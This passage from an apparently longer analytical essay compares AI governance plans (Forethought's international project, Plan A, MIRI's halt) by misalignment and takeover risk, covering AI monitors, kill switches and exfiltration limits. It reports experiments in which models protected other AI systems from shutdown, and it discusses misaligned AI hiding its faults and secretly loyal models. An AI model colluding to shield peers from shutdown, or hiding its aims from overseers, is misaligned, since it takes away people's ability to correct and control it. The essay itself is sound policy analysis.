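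In a later note, Forethought leans towards a single developer. It tentatively prefers an international project to the main alternatives (an American government project, regulated private companies, and a UN-led global project). The international project would have at least a short monopoly on AGI, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than any human expert. With no rival about to overtake it, the project could pause for a few months at a time while AI was improving fastest. Forethought wants the pauses to come once AI systems can do safety research. It thinks people could control or pay such systems, even if they were imperfectly aligned, as long as they were only around human level.

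The note models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding countries, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the others. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model parameters, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

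Forethought designed these checks mainly to stop one country from becoming a world dictator, but some of them would also help against misalignment. A lone developer judges its own product, whereas under this plan nine governments could each overrule the developer by forcing a shutdown. They would still have to notice any fault, and all nine would rely on the same project for information about it.

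Forethought, which advocates a single project, has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note, for two reasons related to misalignment. It now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, which would give competing companies more time to learn. It also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, which would lower each company's *p* without a monopoly.

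### Plan A: a slower pace and more developers

Most of the arguments for concentration assume that more developers means more racing. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which is meant to allow many developers without more racing. The group doesn't expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily, so it doesn't rely on a careful leader. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

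Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. He doesn't think governments would need to create new developers to prevent one, because other companies will catch up by themselves if progress is slow enough and everybody publishes their research. Under the deal, each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and every country could check what the others were doing.

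*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes its safety arrangements. Existing companies would keep training models in data centres that both countries inspect, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when the systems were about as capable as the best human experts, then spend years using them to work on alignment. These systems might themselves be misaligned, so the plan relies on guarding them. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. The data centres' external connections would be so slow that copying a model out over them would take decades.

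The pause matters more to Plan A than the number of developers does. If one failure were enough to cause a catastrophe, failures were independent, and the world would accept a total risk of 15%, each of three developers could have a failure probability of about 5%. With 24 developers, each would have to stay below 0.7%. Plan A avoids needing such low probabilities only because it pauses development at a level where guards can deal with a single failure. Alexander accepts that none of these safeguards would work on a true superintelligence.

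AI systems from rival companies may be poor guards, because models from several developers protected other AI systems from being shut down in the experiments described earlier. A second concern is that publishing all research would make developers more alike. If one company finds a sound alignment method, the others can adopt it, but a subtle mistake in a popular method would spread just as fast. Plan A would therefore probably make failures more correlated, which helps if the shared method works.

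Plan A keeps one important advantage of closed models, which is that a developer could still withdraw its own model. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the trained parameters), so rivals could still learn how to build a similar model (Axios, *First look*).

A slowdown also increases the danger if the deal later collapses, because factories keep making chips during it. If computing power doubled every six months, there would be 16 times as much after two years, and in Gan's model that would make research four times as fast. Plan A proposes that the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, so that a renewed race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

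The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### MIRI's four futures

MIRI's researchers reject both concentrating AI development and spreading it among many developers. In 2025 they compared four possible futures. In one, the US government runs a national project and races to control AI development worldwide. In another, AI is lightly regulated, much as it is today. In a third, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI considers the risk unacceptable in all three. It prefers the fourth, in which governments build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, which MIRI calls an off switch, and then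 agree to halt frontier development.

Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence would probably be fatal whoever built it. If any developer has a 99% chance of failing, a national project has at most a 1% chance of avoiding that outcome.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree that racing is likely to end in disaster and that leaders should seek an international agreement. They differ over how far AI should advance in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let it reach the level of top human experts because those systems could help solve alignment, whereas MIRI would stop sooner. Their positions are close enough that in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who both work at the AI Futures Project, name either group's agreement as a good use of the extra time a temporary slowdown would provide.

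MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a halt has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. They also accept that their proposed agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of that too.

### Relying on other AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are nearly as pessimistic as MIRI about each system, yet they tentatively prefer many systems to one. They differ mainly because they think a well-behaved minority could protect some of what people care about, while MIRI expects a single misaligned superintelligence to be lethal. The difference between a 90% and a 99% chance of failure explains little of their preference. Their own timing model weakens their case, since they suspect that the first very capable system would usually defeat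 the second before the later one had any defences.

Naam reaches the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. He expects failures but thinks society will survive them because many people will have their own AI, so his argument doesn't require a particular estimate of *p*. It depends almost entirely on whether failures can be contained and how severe they are. Someone could agree with him about the systems of 2026, which have done modest harm so far, and still agree with MIRI about superintelligence.

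The game theorists mostly take the number of developers as given and ask whether the players can restrain themselves. In RAND's model of two rival states, the deciding factor is how much harm misalignment would do. Restraint can last if the harm would be great enough, so the two rivals are safer when they believe in the danger than when they don't. Gan similarly concludes that a common rule on speed can lower the risk as much as a merger, so the number of developers matters mainly when there is no such rule.

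### What the forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project's best-known figures are a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed and about 40% if governments cap the risk that companies may take. They come from a worked example with three frontier companies and an 18-month takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same example, defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The drop from 75% to about 40% is therefore a judgement made without data.

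In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how a cap on risk would work. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government might cap it at, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. A company could then advance faster by making a good case that its systems were safe. Companies would also have a reason to agree to switch to safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because the switch would lower each company's assessed risk.

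If the limit applies to each company separately, the total risk depends on how many companies there are. Suppose each one runs a risk of exactly 1% every month for 18 months, independently of the others, and one failure is enough. The total risk is 17% with one company, 42% with three and 60% with five. A government that wanted more developers would have to tighten the limit on each of them to keep the total risk the same.

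Lifland and colleagues call this the ideal system but warn that risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. By December, Lifland was instead recommending limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI does AI research, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover. This seems more pessimistic than the 40% figure, perhaps because a cap on risk would also change which systems companies build, while a limit on computing power would mostly provide more time.

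Broader forecasts of AI risk vary widely. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, so commercial motives are a poor explanation for the result. Alexander also quotes estimates from Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, and from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning and has said between 10% and 50%.

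The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites much lower estimates from experts: a 0.3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts these with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that humanity dies out within a few decades.

Part of the gap exists because the AI Futures Project's 75% applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens, while the experts' 2% covers every possible future up to 2050. But this can't explain all of it. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 75% risk and nothing else could cause a catastrophe, an expert who gave 2% would have to think such a takeoff less than 3% likely before 2050. Most of the experts presumably think a takeoff is less dangerous, as well as less likely, than the AI Futures Project does.

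None of these forecasts gives the risk of misalignment separately for one developer and for many. Gan's figures for two, three, and four or five racing developers come closest, but they are calculated from the 75%, so its uncertainty carries over to them. One critic of Anthropic's strategy guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 20% even in a scenario the critic considered optimistic, with Anthropic three months ahead. The critic gave no matching guess for the same scenario without the lead, so the figure doesn't show how much the lead would change the risk.

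A forecaster could supply the missing comparison by estimating the risk in two worlds, one where a single developer has most of the computing power and one where five share it equally. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes forecasts of catastrophic risks from several AI models on a public dashboard, so it could add these estimates with little extra work. However, forecasters might imagine that the single developer arose because a war had led the government to take over the industry, and give that world a higher risk because of the war. To isolate the effect of the number of developers, they would have to imagine two worlds that were otherwise alike.

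### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The largest disagreement is about how quickly *p* falls with time. Amodei thinks another year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk, Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be enough. Kokotajlo's main reason is that a clever misaligned system could hide its faults until it no longer had to, so researchers can't simply test for failures and fix them one by one. He also expects that developers will have to stop and redo some of the work several times on the way to superintelligence.

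Whether a lead is worth having depends on which of these estimates is right. If two years is enough, a merged American project with a lead of a year or so might do much of the work by itself. If the work takes ten years, no realistic lead is long enough, and only a slowdown agreed between governments would give enough time. This is largely why the AI Futures Project can favour many companies. It doesn't expect a single company to have a long enough lead, which would be the main benefit of having only one.

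Analysts also disagree about what the American lead consists of. Lifland measures it in time and finds it far too short. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, argues that the real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. This advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The United States could then slow down now and still be able to move faster later.

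Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so an American project with nine times China's chips would go three times as fast as China. If four American companies split those chips equally and China pooled its own, each company would go only one and a half times as fast. The computing advantage that would let the United States slow down is therefore partly a reason to merge the American projects, though Parrack's colleagues at Forethought argued against merging in 2024 for other reasons.

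Naam and MIRI disagree more about containment than about any other quantity. The AI Futures Project takes a position between theirs, trusting other AI systems and guarded data centres to contain AI only up to the human level. There is less open disagreement about severity, because nearly everyone who worries about superintelligence agrees that an uncontained failure would be terrible.

### When only human power divides them

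Some authors agree about misalignment but disagree about how many developers there should be. The clearest case is Forethought's two notes, neither of which claims that one project would be much less likely to produce a misaligned system than well-regulated companies. The first note advises against a Western project mainly because it would concentrate power, and the second accepts a monopoly mainly on the condition that no single country controls it.

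A simple formula shows how the two dangers combine. Let *M* be the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, *G* the chance that a small group of people seizes lasting control if it doesn't, and *w* how bad that would be, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as the catastrophe). Then

expected loss = *M* + (1 − *M*) × *G* × *w*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M* is 20% and *G* is 40% with one developer, while *M* is 30% and *G* is 10% with five. If rule by a small group is as bad as extinction, the expected loss is 52% with one developer and 37% with five. If it is a fifth as bad, the figures are 26% and 31%, so one developer is better. The two arrangements tie when *w* is 0.4. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about which arrangement is better because one thinks a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction and the other thinks it would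 be a quarter as bad.

The formula also shows why human power hardly features in MIRI's argument about who should build superintelligence. A small group can rule through AI only if the AI obeys it. Assuming alignment is solved, Forethought has estimated a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control. A *G* of 23% adds at most six percentage points to the expected loss if *M* is 75%, but up to 22 if *M* is 5%. People who think alignment is fairly easy should therefore worry more about who owns the AI, and that question becomes more important if a policy makes misalignment rarer.

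The AI Futures Project worries about both misalignment and concentration of power. It warns that even if companies somehow align their systems, a tiny group, or one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence would be useful in every kind of political struggle, unlike nuclear weapons, which a president can't easily use to become dictator at home. The project expects Plan A to reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 15%, so it has good reason to care about the other 85% of cases.

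Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would be hard to restrain. The project would have little commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, if only because those companies would have to share access to one president. Its staff would also have less fear of being caught training a model to be secretly loyal to one person, since fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect it.

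That last danger overlaps with misalignment because much the same checks, such as testing by rival experts, might reveal either a secret loyalty or an aim nobody intended. If having several developers makes secret loyalties easier to find, it should also make unintended aims easier to find, and Forethought's case against a merger would then be partly about misalignment. The overlap is only partial, because planting a loyalty leaves evidence that an accidental fault does not, such as altered training data or a colleague's nervous behavior.

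The designer of a single project could try to reproduce these checks. For example, several companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company that stops selling good products to the public loses to its competitors, but there may be nobody strong enough to stop a single project from ignoring its own rules.
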